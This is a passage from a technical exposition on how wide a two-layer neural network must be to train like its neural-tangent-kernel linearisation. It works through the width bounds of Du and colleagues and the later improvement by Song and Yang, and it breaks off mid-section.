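# How wide a two-layer neural network must be to train like its linearisation, and how tight the known width bounds are

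## The network, its linearisation, and what staying near it means

A two-layer neural network computes many weighted sums of its input, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and adds up the results. Each weighted sum, together with the nonlinear function applied to it, is a hidden unit, and the number of hidden units is the network's width. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which takes small steps in whatever direction lowers the error on a set of examples fastest. Because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights, gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach a good fit.

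In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that as a network's width grows without limit, gradient descent on the network becomes equivalent to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. They named this kernel the neural tangent kernel. Real networks have finite width, so later theorems give widths at which the equivalence holds approximately. Those widths differ by many orders of magnitude, both from one another and from the widths that seem to be enough in practice.

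The required width matters because linear models are among the few that theorists can analyse well. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) works out how well linearised networks predict on new data under various assumptions. These results apply to a trained network only if it is wide enough to behave like its linearisation.

### The network and its kernel

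Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of each input and m the width. The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x),

where the sum runs over the m hidden units, wⱼ is the weight vector of unit j, aⱼ is its output weight and σ is the bending function, known as the activation. This is the set-up of Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. They draw each wⱼ from a standard Gaussian, pick each aⱼ as +1 or −1 at random, and then train only the wⱼ. Their activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Other theorems need a smooth activation such as tanh. The factor 1/√m is there because m terms with random signs mostly cancel and leave a sum of size about √m, so dividing by √m keeps the starting output at order one whatever the width.

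The loss is half the sum of squared errors, L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label of example i. The simplest version of training is gradient flow, dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The linearisation is the first-order Taylor expansion of the output in the weights, taken at the starting weights wⱼ(0):

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ(0) · x) (wⱼ − wⱼ(0)) · x,

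where f₀ is the output at the start. It is a straight-line function of the weights but still a curved function of the input x. The quantities σ′(wⱼ(0) · x) x act as features, frozen at their random starting values, and training can only change how much each one counts.

The tangent kernel matrix H(t) is the n by n matrix of inner products between the output gradients at pairs of training inputs. Since aⱼ² = 1, its entries are

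Hᵢₖ(t) = (xᵢ · xₖ) × (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ(t) · xᵢ) σ′(wⱼ(t) · xₖ).

For ReLU, σ′ is 1 when a unit is active on an input and 0 otherwise, so the entry is the inner product of the two inputs times the fraction of hidden units active on both.

This matrix governs training. Let r be the vector of residuals, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate of change of f(xᵢ) is its gradient in the weights times the velocity of the weights. Under gradient flow that velocity is minus the sum over k of rₖ times the gradient of f(xₖ). Multiplying out gives

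dr/dt = −H(t) r.

The equation is exact at any width. The linearised network satisfies the same equation with H(0) in place of H(t). Since H(0) is constant, the solution is r(t) = exp(−H(0)t) r(0). On the training data, any difference between the network and its linearisation therefore comes from the difference between H(t) and H(0).

As m grows, the average over hidden units in H(0) converges to its expected value over one random weight vector. The limit is the infinite-width tangent kernel matrix H∞, whose smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is the least factor by which it stretches any vector. (Some papers divide the matrix by n, which makes their λ₀ smaller by the same factor; here λ₀ refers to the undivided matrix.) Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive for ReLU whenever no two inputs are parallel. Positivity depends on the random initialisation. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent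 Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) shows that with tanh and every weight starting at zero, the kernel matrix reduces to the inner products of the inputs, which is singular once n exceeds d.

Even when λ₀ is positive, it can be small. For a tanh network with both layers trained and 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimates that λ₀ is between 0.048 and 0.066. At λ₀ = 0.05, a factor of 1/λ₀⁴ in a width bound multiplies the bound by 160,000.

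The residual equation shows why λ₀ sets the speed of training. ‖r‖² changes at the rate −2rᵀH(t)r, which is at most −2λ_min(H(t))‖r‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If λ_min(H(t)) stays above λ₀/2 throughout training, then ‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t)‖r(0)‖², so the training error goes to zero exponentially fast.

### Three senses of "near"

Papers on this subject use "near" in at least three senses when they describe a wide network as staying near its initialisation or its linearisation.

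One sense concerns the weights. The velocity of each weight vector carries a factor 1/√m, and for inputs of length one its size is at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖. Integrating this over the exponential decay above shows that no weight vector ever moves further than

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀√m).

(Du and colleagues mistakenly omit the 2, which changes no exponent.) So each hidden unit barely moves when m is large. But the weights taken together do move, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) stress in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. The squared movements of the m units are each of order 1/m and add up to a constant, so the Euclidean distance from start to finish does not shrink with width. It cannot shrink, because the output has to change by a fixed amount to reach the label and the gradient has bounded length.

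In a second sense, staying near the linearisation means that the kernel H(t) stays close to H(0). Liu and colleagues show that the kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and nearly constant wherever the second derivative is small. In a two-layer network with smooth activation, the mixed second derivatives between the weights of different hidden units are zero. The matrix of second derivatives is therefore block diagonal, and its spectral norm is that of its largest block, which is of order 1/√m. ReLU has no useful second derivative, so Du and colleagues instead count the units that switch on or off. If a unit's weights move by at most R, the unit can switch for input xᵢ only if |wⱼ(0) · xᵢ| < R, which happens with probability at most 2R/√(2π).

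The kernel can change even when every weight moves very little. Liu and colleagues pass a wide network's output through one more nonlinear function φ. Individual weights may still barely move, but the kernel now has a factor φ′(f)², which changes by a fixed amount as the output f moves to its label, however wide the network is.

For applications, the most important sense of staying near the linearisation is that the outputs stay close. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, observe that any smooth model trains like its linearisation for a short while, and call training "lazy" when the two paths remain close until training stops. The comparison is between the trained network and a linearised model trained separately in the same way. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) splits this gap into the Taylor error at the weights the network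 has reached and the difference that arises because the two sets of weights follow different paths. For a class of losses with strictly positive curvature, it proves that the total gap stays below a constant times a power of log m, divided by √m, at all times and not only on the training inputs.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, cover all three senses in a single theorem for fully connected networks under squared loss. As m grows, the output gap, the change in the kernel and the total weight movement divided by √m are all of order 1/√m, so the total weight movement itself stays of constant order. The theorem is asymptotic and does not specify how its constants depend on the data, so it cannot be used to determine whether m = 10,000 is enough.

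Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that if the network and its linearisation are close on average over new inputs, then by the triangle inequality the square roots of their test errors are close too. Results about the linearisation's test error therefore carry over approximately to the network. Closeness at the training points alone is not enough, since both models may fit those points perfectly and still differ elsewhere.

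The way one measures movement also affects what one can prove. Zhu points out that if the size of a weight change is the largest movement of any single unit, the second derivative has size √m instead of 1/√m. Combined with a movement bound that does not shrink with width, this gives a useless error estimate of order √m, and Zhu concludes that the proof has to use Euclidean distance. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because Zhu's own theorem bounds the movement of each unit by order 1/√m, and multiplying √m by the square of that bound gives an error of order 1/√m. The useless estimate comes from combining a second-derivative bound in one measure with a movement bound in the other.

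### What width and output scale do to the error

A single hidden unit shows how the linearisation's error grows as a weight moves away from its starting value. For f(w) = tanh(w), with input 1 and starting weight 0.5, the initial slope is 0.786. If the weight rises by 0.1, the linearisation predicts an increase of 0.0786 in the output and the true increase is 0.0749, an error of about 5 per cent of the true change. If the weight rises by 1, the linearisation predicts 0.786 and the true increase is 0.443, an error of more than three quarters of the true change. Making the weight change ten times larger therefore makes the error about ninety times larger, close to the hundredfold growth of a purely quadratic error.

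Suppose the linearised output has to rise by 0.786. A single unit would have to move by 1. A hundred identical units with 1/√m scaling need to move by only 0.1 each, because together they contribute 100 × 0.0786 / √100 = 0.786. A single unit whose output is multiplied by 10 also needs to move by only 0.1.

| Network | Movement per unit | Total Euclidean movement | Predicted rise | True rise | Error |
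|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| 100 units | 0.1 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.749 | 0.037 |
| 1 unit, output × 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.749 | 0.037 |

The multiplier in the last row is the output scale α, so the model predicts αf(x) instead of f(x). Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α², which keeps the speed of training comparable across values of α. Each weight then moves 1/α times as fast, but each unit of movement changes the output α times as much, so the residual equation is unchanged. The bound on the movement of each weight vector becomes 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀α√m), which shrinks as α or the width m grows.

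Chizat and colleagues condense this into one number, which for squared loss is

κ = (1/α) × ‖αf₀ − y‖ × ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²,

with Df and D²f the first and second derivatives of the output in the weights at the start. When κ is much smaller than 1, the loss falls a long way before the gradient has changed much, and training is lazy. Raising α shrinks κ through the factor 1/α. Raising the width shrinks κ through D²f, which is of order 1/√m while Df stays at order one.

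Scaling by α helps only if the starting output f₀ is zero, because otherwise αf₀ grows with α and the gain disappears. One remedy, which *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes, is to subtract the starting output from the model. Another is paired initialisation, in which every hidden unit starts with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so the two cancel and the starting output is zero for every input.

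Liu and colleagues object that output scaling does not explain why wide networks become linear. Multiplying the output by α amounts to dividing the labels by α, which is a different and easier learning problem, and it works by reducing the distance to the label. Width leaves that distance unchanged and flattens the function instead. The objection seems right as an account of the mechanism. In the two middle columns of the table, a hundred units cover the same total distance as one, whereas the rescaled unit covers a tenth of it. However, width bounds depend on both effects through the same product α√m, so a theorem that allows a large α can require far fewer units.

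If α shrinks like 1/√m, the product stays fixed as the network grows, the overall multiplier is 1/m, and widening the network no longer makes it lazy. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places this case at one end of a scale and the ordinary 1/√m network at the other, and warns that varying the width while holding α constant inadvertently moves the network along that scale.

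### Two kernels and two conditions

The network's own linearisation uses H(0), the kernel of one random draw of m units, while the infinite-width theory uses H∞. A finite network can stay very close to its linearisation while differing noticeably from the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel of their networks changed during training by an amount close to order 1/m, while the starting kernel differed from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√m. Predictions of the training curves were therefore more accurate from H(0) than from H∞. Similarly, a network of ten ReLU units with a very large output scale α will follow its own linearisation closely, but the fraction of units active on two given inputs can only be a multiple of one tenth, which is a crude estimate of the infinite-width value. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026)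 separately bounds the gap between the network and its linearisation and the gap between the linearised network and the limiting kernel.

Almost every width bound combines two conditions that match these two gaps. The concentration condition requires enough hidden units that, except with some small probability δ over the random starting weights, H(0) is close to H∞, typically within λ₀/4. The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then at least 3λ₀/4, because a perturbation of that size moves no eigenvalue by more than λ₀/4. H(0) is an average of m independent matrices, one per hidden unit, so its error falls as 1/√m. With paired initialisation, only m/2 of the matrices are independent.

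The drift condition requires enough units that H(t) stays within another λ₀/4 of H(0) throughout training. In Zhu's theorem it requires far more units than the other condition, and its proof has to deal with a circular dependence. The kernel changes little if the weights move little, the weights move little if the residuals shrink fast, and the residuals shrink fast if the kernel changes little.

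Du and colleagues avoid the circularity by comparing two distances. Let R be how far every weight vector can move before the kernel could change by λ₀/4, and let R′ be the farthest any weight vector can move if the residuals shrink at the expected rate. Suppose R′ < R and some weight vector reaches distance R. Until the first time this happens, the kernel is stable, so the residuals shrink at the expected rate and no weight vector moves farther than R′. This contradicts a weight vector having reached R, so none ever does. Since R does not depend on the width m and R′ falls as 1/√m, R′ is smaller than R when m is large enough.

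A drift tolerance of λ₀/4 is enough for the network to fit its data, but it only loosely guarantees that the network stays near its linearisation. Subtracting the two residual equations and bounding the difference shows that, under these two conditions, the training outputs of the network and its linearisation could differ at some point by up to 4/27, or about 15 per cent, of the length of the initial residual vector. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent requires a drift tolerance about twelve times tighter, and therefore roughly 150 times as many units if drift falls as 1/√m. A network can also fit its data without staying near its linearisation. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output layer that gradient descent provably trains to a good fit while the kernel changes substantially. Fitting requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero, which is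 possible even when the kernel changes a lot.

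## The first explicit bound: width growing as the sixth power of the sample size

In October 2018 Du and colleagues proved that a width given by an explicit formula in n and λ₀ is sufficient for gradient descent to drive the training error to zero. Their proof shows that the kernel stays close to its starting value, but only as a step towards this result.

Du and colleagues describe a paper by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang, from earlier in 2018, as the closest to theirs. Li and Liang noticed that most hidden units keep the same on-off state on most inputs throughout training, and used this to prove that gradient descent works for wide two-layer networks with a classification loss. But the width their theorem requires grows without bound as the target error shrinks, while the width in Du and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the target error.

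### The theorem

The network is the ReLU network of the previous section, with only the hidden weights trained. Every input has length one and every label is at most some constant in size. If m is at least a constant times

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, gradient flow satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t) ‖r(0)‖²

at every time t, where r is the vector of residuals. The October 2018 version gives the width as n⁶/λ₀⁴ and claims the result "with high probability", which leaves δ inside the unstated constant. The form with δ³ appears in Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, who restate the theorem before building on it.

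The theorem first assumed that λ₀ is positive. In the ICLR 2019 version, Du and colleagues assumed instead that no two inputs are parallel, and proved that this makes λ₀ positive. Their proof treats each input xᵢ as a function of a weight vector w that equals xᵢ when w · xᵢ ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. The eigenvalue λ₀ is positive exactly when these n functions are linearly independent. The function for xᵢ jumps on the plane of weight vectors perpendicular to xᵢ. If no two inputs are parallel, that plane contains a point that lies on none of the other planes. Near that point the other functions are constant and cannot cancel the jump, so the function for xᵢ must have coefficient zero in any linear combination that equals zero. This holds for every input, so the functions are linearly independent.

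The argument does not determine how large λ₀ is. Arora and colleagues give the entry of H∞ for two inputs with inner product s as s(π − arccos s)/(2π). The smallest eigenvalue of H∞, λ₀, is at most that of the 2 by 2 block for any two inputs. If those inputs are an angle θ apart, the block's smallest eigenvalue is 1/2 − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π), which is about θ/(2π) for small θ. A single pair of inputs 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart therefore keeps λ₀ below 0.019, which makes the factor 1/λ₀⁴ at least about eight million. Each tenfold reduction in the angle multiplies this lower bound by at least ten thousand. Near-duplicates are common in real data, so the theorem can require enormous widths even when n is small.

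### The proof

The proof begins with the concentration condition. Each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent terms of size at most one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean, bounds the error in each entry by order √(log(n/δ)/m), where the logarithm allows the bound to hold for all n² entries at once. The spectral norm of the error matrix, the most by which it can stretch a vector, is at most the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and so at most n times the largest entry in absolute value. A width of 8n² log(2n²/δ)/λ₀² is therefore enough to bring this norm below λ₀/4.

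The drift condition is harder because the weights at time t depend on the starting weights, so one cannot average over the two as if they were independent. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an event that depends only on the starting weights. For unit j and input xᵢ, the event is that some weight vector within distance R of wⱼ(0) would change the unit's on-off state on xᵢ. If the event does not occur, the unit cannot flip on xᵢ while its weights stay within that distance.

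By the bound in the previous section, the event has probability at most 2R/√(2π). Du and Rangarajan (2022), in *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, call this an anti-concentration bound. Unlike a concentration inequality, which limits how far a random quantity strays from its mean, it limits how much probability can lie near a single value. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and the bound works because few units start close enough to zero to cross it.

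An entry Hᵢₖ can change only through units that flip on xᵢ or on xₖ, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Summed over all n² entries, the expected total change is at most 4n²R/√(2π). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Except with probability δ, then, the total change is at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ). The spectral norm of H(t) − H(0) is no larger than this total, and setting the total equal to λ₀/4 gives

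R = √(2π) δλ₀/(16n²) ≈ 0.16 δλ₀/n².

While every weight vector stays within R of its start, the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ₀/2.

The movement bound from the previous section guarantees that no weight vector travels further than R′ = 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m) as long as that eigenvalue condition holds. The √n arises because the gradient for one weight vector is a sum of n terms, one per example, and Du and colleagues allow for the case where all of them point the same way. The 1/λ₀ arises because the weights keep moving until the residuals decay, which takes a time of order 1/λ₀.

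By the argument from contradiction in the previous section, R′ < R is enough for both conditions to hold forever. Substituting the two formulas and solving for m gives

m > 163 n⁵ ‖r(0)‖² / (λ₀⁴δ²).

The last quantity to bound is the size of the starting residuals. The random output signs make the starting output zero on average. Its variance on each input is 1/2, because ReLU passes only the positive half of a Gaussian. (Du and colleagues put the variance at 1, which affects only the constant.) With labels of size one, the expected value of ‖r(0)‖² is 1.5n, so Markov's inequality again gives ‖r(0)‖² ≤ 1.5n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying the factors together gives a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

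### Where each factor comes from

The required width is proportional to the square of R′√m/R, so if the proof's bound on either distance is loose by some factor, the width bound grows by the square of that factor.

| Factor in m | Step that produces it |
|---|---|
| n⁴ | Adding up the changes in all n² kernel entries to bound the spectral norm |
| 1/λ₀² | Keeping the kernel's drift below λ₀/4 |
| 1/δ² | Markov's inequality applied to the kernel's drift |
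| n | Letting all n gradient terms point the same way |
| 1/λ₀² | Weights moving for a time of order 1/λ₀ |
| n/δ | Size of the starting residuals, by Markov's inequality |

The lecture notes by Du and Rangarajan make the two sources of 1/λ₀² easier to see. They state that a width of order n⁶/ε² keeps H(t) within ε of H(0), omitting the factors of λ₀ and δ. Restoring those factors gives a width of order n⁶/(λ₀²δ³ε²), and setting ε = λ₀/4 gives the other 1/λ₀².

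The n⁴ factor looks the loosest. A matrix whose n² entries all have absolute value c has a spectral norm of at most nc, but the absolute values sum to n²c. Replacing the sum by the square root of the sum of squares would therefore make R larger by a factor of n and the required width smaller by a factor of n². Du and colleagues wrote that they expected a more refined analysis to improve the bound, and later proofs lowered the exponent of n.

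The labels affect the required width only through ‖r(0)‖². If they have typical size B instead of 1, the expected value of ‖r(0)‖² is n(B² + 1/2), so the required width grows as B² for large labels. With paired initialisation, the network's output starts at zero, so ‖r(0)‖² = ‖y‖² and the bound is proportional to ‖y‖². The theorem gives the same width for labels that follow a simple pattern and labels drawn at random if the two label vectors have the same norm.

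The constant that the theorem leaves out can also be worked out. The proof can fail in three places (the concentration step and the two uses of Markov's inequality), so each may have a failure probability of only δ/3. For labels of size one, the condition becomes roughly

m > 6,600 n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

### Why the failure probability enters as a cube

The factor 1/δ³ comes from Markov's inequality and has little to do with neural networks. The inequality uses only the mean of a random quantity, not the fact that the quantity here is a sum of many independent terms.

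The kernel's drift can be bounded by counting the units at risk of flipping. For a fixed input, whether unit j is at risk depends only on wⱼ(0), and the starting weights of different units are independent. The number of units at risk is therefore a sum of m independent zero-or-one variables, each equal to one with probability at most p = 2R/√(2π). By a Chernoff bound, which is an exponential tail bound for such sums, this number exceeds 2mp with probability at most exp(−mp/3). If mp ≥ 3 log(n/δ), the number is at most 2mp for all n inputs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

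One can then choose R = √(2π)λ₀/(32n²), which does not involve δ, and this removes the factor of 1/δ² from the width bound. The constant in R is halved, which multiplies the constant in the width bound by 4. The argument also requires m ≥ 48n² log(n/δ)/λ₀, which is far weaker than the drift condition.

The starting residuals are just as easy to bound, because the output at initialisation is a sum of m independent terms with random signs and its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The chance that |f₀(xᵢ)| exceeds z is at most 2 exp(−z²/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest |f₀(xᵢ)| over all n inputs is therefore at most √(2 log(2n/δ)). This replaces the factor n/δ with n log(n/δ), and paired initialisation removes the logarithm as well.

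With both changes, the width is of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, up to logarithms in n/δ. Later bounds also depend only logarithmically on δ. For example, *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) cites a width of n⁴ log³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴ from Song and Yang. The difference matters most when δ is small. Lowering δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent multiplies the required width by a million under the original theorem, but by at most a modest constant with exponential tail bounds.

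### Finite steps, and training both layers

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and Du and colleagues prove a second theorem for ordinary gradient descent with step size η. The required width is the same. If η is of order λ₀/n², then after k steps

‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖r(0)‖².

The new difficulty is that a unit can flip in the middle of a step, so the output no longer changes exactly as the kernel predicts. Du and colleagues split the units, for each input, into those that cannot flip within distance R and those that might. The units that cannot flip contribute the change that the kernel predicts. The others act as an error term, which is small because there are few of them. Up to constants, one step then multiplies ‖r‖² by at most

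1 − ηλ₀ + 2ηn²R + 2ηn^(3/2)R + η²n².

The terms containing R come from units that might flip, and choosing R as a small constant times λ₀/n² makes them small compared with ηλ₀. The term η²n² comes from the overshoot of taking a finite step, and is why the step size must be small. It covers the worst case, where the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue is as big as n, which happens only when nearly all the inputs point in the same direction.

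Training the output weights as well increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor. If the output weights all stay within λ₀/(16n²) of their starting values of +1 or −1, their movement changes each kernel entry by at most about λ₀/(8n²). This bound holds with certainty, so the required width has no further power of 1/δ. The logarithmic factor arises because the speed of an output weight depends on how strongly its hidden unit responds to the inputs, and the strongest response among all m units and n inputs is of order √log(mn/δ). The output weights also add a second matrix to the kernel, but that matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only speed up training.

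### The bound applied to Du and colleagues' own experiment

Du and colleagues tested their findings on synthetic data, with n = 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d = 1,000 dimensions and labels drawn from a standard Gaussian. They ran 100 steps of gradient descent on networks of several widths. The theorem assumes bounded labels, which Gaussian labels are not, but this doesn't matter because the proof uses only the length of the label vector, which is close to √n here.

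The closed form for the kernel gives λ₀ for such data without training. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions have an inner product s of about 0.03. For small s, arccos s is close to π/2 − s, so the kernel entry is about s/4 + s²/(2π), and the s² term is tiny. The diagonal entries, where s = 1, equal 1/2. So H∞ is close to one quarter of the matrix of inner products plus one quarter of the identity. With as many inputs as dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products is close to zero, so λ₀ ≈ 1/4. The neglected s² terms lower this by roughly 0.01 at most.

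With δ = 0.01 and the constant equal to one, the theorem gives

m = 10¹⁸ × 4⁴ × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶.

With the constant of 6,600, the width is about 1.7 × 10³⁰. The eigenvalues of H∞ average 1/2, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/2, and even the best possible data set of 1,000 examples would reduce the width only by a factor of 16.

No computer can train such a network. A terabyte of memory holds about 2.5 × 10¹¹ weights at four bytes each, enough for 250 million hidden units when d = 1,000. The theorem requires at least 10¹⁸ times as many hidden units.

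During training, Du and colleagues recorded the loss, the fraction of the mn on-off states that differed from their starting values, and the largest distance that any weight vector had moved from its start. In wider networks the loss fell faster, a smaller fraction of the states changed, and the largest movement was smaller. They suggest that the loss falls faster because H(t) is more stable at larger widths, so its smallest eigenvalue stays larger.

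These results agree with the mechanism of the proof, but they do not test the exponent 6, because n was the same throughout and the proof's conditions are far from holding at any width that fits in memory. If a fraction q of the mn states flips, the total change in the kernel entries is at most 2n²q. The proof requires this bound to be below λ₀/4, so at most one state in 32 million may flip. A network of 10,000 units has only ten million states on 1,000 inputs, so the proof's condition would not allow even one flip.

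The bound on weight movement is loose by a smaller amount. Arora and colleagues show that in very wide networks whose starting output is close to zero, the total Euclidean movement of all the weights is close to √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y). This is about 50 for the data in this experiment, so a typical weight vector moves about 50/√m. The bound used in the proof, with zero starting output, is 8,000/√m, or 160 times as large. The required width grows with the square of this bound, so the looseness increases it by a factor of about 26,000. That is a small part of the total excess. Most of the rest comes from R, where the proof sums the changes in all n² entries and assumes that each weight vector moves straight along the input on which it might flip.

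The δ³ accounts for another part. With exponential tail bounds, paired initialisation and all constants included, the condition is m > 652 n⁵‖y‖²/λ₀⁴, or about 1.7 × 10²³ units for this experiment. That is ten million times fewer than 1.7 × 10³⁰ but still about 10¹⁵ times more units than a terabyte can hold.

By contrast, the concentration condition requires a width that is nearly feasible. With δ = 0.01, the formula above gives about 2.4 billion units, but it assumes that the inner product of any pair of inputs could be 1. Using the actual inner products, which are about 0.03, lowers the requirement to roughly five million.

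The training speed guaranteed by the theorem is also pessimistic. The step size λ₀/n² is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and with steps that small the theorem guarantees that the squared error falls by a factor of e only after about 32 million steps. For these data the largest eigenvalue of H∞ is only about 1.25, so the linearised network can be trained with a step size of 0.8. Its slowest component then shrinks by a fifth at every step, and 100 steps reduce it by a factor of several billion. This is consistent with Du and colleagues stopping after 100 steps.

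Counting weights suggests that a much smaller width might be enough. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Soudry and Carmon that if md ≥ n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. One hidden unit would satisfy that condition in this experiment. The result does not show that gradient descent reaches such a minimum, and a single ReLU unit with a fixed output sign cannot fit 1,000 random labels because it cannot produce outputs of both signs. Even so, the number of weights alone constrains the width very little when the dimension is large.

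### From fitting to staying near the kernel's predictions

Arora and colleagues extended the proof to show that the network's training error follows the curve that the infinite-width kernel predicts. Let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞. They prove that after k steps the length of the residual vector is within ε of

√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ · y)² ).

This is the error of a linear model that starts from zero output and trains with the fixed kernel H∞. The error along each eigenvector of H∞ decays at its own rate, so two label vectors with the same norm can take very different times to fit. In experiments on two classes of images from MNIST and CIFAR, true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and the networks fitted them faster than random labels.

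To get the starting output close to zero, Arora and colleagues draw the starting weights with a small standard deviation s in place of 1. Shrinking the weights makes flips more likely, because a unit that starts with a weighted sum of typical size s needs to move only about that far to change state. The allowed radius R shrinks in proportion to s, so even the basic fitting theorem now needs 1/s² times as many units, or n⁶/(λ₀⁴s²δ³). For the training curve to stay within ε of the prediction, they require s to be of order εδ/√n and m to be of order n⁷/(λ₀⁴s²δ⁴ε²). Substituting the largest allowed s gives

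m of order n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴).

In Du and colleagues' experiment, with δ = 0.01, ε equal to 1 per cent of the length of the label vector and the constant equal to one, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴⁰ units, or 10¹⁴ times the width needed for fitting alone. Some of the increase comes from requiring more accuracy. A factor of 10⁶ comes from three more powers of 1/δ, two of which arise from shrinking the starting weights until the initial output is negligible. Paired initialisation would make the initial output exactly zero without shrinking the weights, so those two powers are an artefact of this particular proof.

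## Lowering the worst-case exponent from six to two

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the width that Du and colleagues needed from n⁶/λ₀⁴ to n⁴/λ₀⁴. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, reduced it again, to n²/λ₀². Both are worst-case bounds that hold for any inputs of length one and any labels of bounded size, provided λ₀ is positive. Song and Yang improve the bound by proving more about the network Du and colleagues studied, while Munteanu and colleagues study a network with a much larger output scale.

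### From the sixth power to the fourth

Song and Yang keep the structure of Du and colleagues' proof, which compares R, the distance a weight vector can safely move, with R′, the maximum distance it can move. They make R larger and leave R′ unchanged.

To bound the spectral norm of H(t) − H(0), they replace the sum of the absolute entries with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As shown in the previous section, this raises R from order λ₀/n² to order λ₀/n and removes a factor of n² from the required width.

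The Frobenius norm helps only if every entry is small at the same time. Markov's inequality is too weak for this, because applying it to each of the n² entries would loosen each bound by a factor of n²/δ. Song and Yang use Bernstein's inequality, an exponential tail bound that, like the Chernoff bound in the previous section, relies on few units starting close enough to zero to flip. The change in any one entry exceeds 3R with probability at most exp(−mR/10), so all n² changes stay below 3R except with probability at most n² exp(−mR/10). (The Frobenius norm is then at most 3nR. Their lemma gives 2nR, which affects only the constant.) Making this probability smaller than δ takes a width of order (n/λ₀) log(n/δ), far less than the drift condition requires.

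For gradient descent with finite steps, Song and Yang set R = λ₀/(64n) and R′ = 4√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m). Solving R′ < R for m gives

m > 65,536 n³ ‖r(0)‖² / λ₀⁴,

and since ‖r(0)‖² is of order n up to logarithms, the width is of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. With the smaller constants of gradient flow and a starting output of zero, the condition is m > 652 n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴. For Du and colleagues' experiment, with 1,000 examples and λ₀ ≈ 1/4, this is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ units. That is a million times fewer than the 1.7 × 10²³ that the previous section reached by improving the tail bounds alone, but still several hundred million times more than fit in a terabyte.

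Another bound from 2019 has the same worst case. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, cite a width of n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴ from Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the input matrix. ‖X‖² reaches its maximum of n when all the inputs point the same way, and the bound is then n⁴/λ₀⁴.

Song and Yang's result depends on the failure probability δ only through logarithms. It includes a factor log³(n/δ), which comes from a rather crude bound on the starting residuals. Using the previous section's tail bound on the starting output would reduce this factor to a single logarithm. Song and Yang also apply their method to Arora and colleagues' theorem on the training curve. There the power of n falls only from seven to six, but the powers of 1/δ again become logarithms.

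### Why "quadratic" needs well-spread data

Song and Yang's paper also circulated under the title *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound*, but its bound for arbitrary data is quartic, and the proof of that bound does not use the matrix Chernoff bound. Its quadratic bound holds only under two further conditions on the inputs.

The Frobenius norm is a loose upper bound on the spectral norm, and the two are equal only for a matrix of rank one. A matrix Chernoff bound avoids this loss by bounding the spectral norm of the error directly. It treats the kernel matrix as an average of m independent random matrices, one per hidden unit. If each unit's matrix is within K of the mean H∞ in spectral norm, Song and Yang's width is of order n³K/λ₀⁴.

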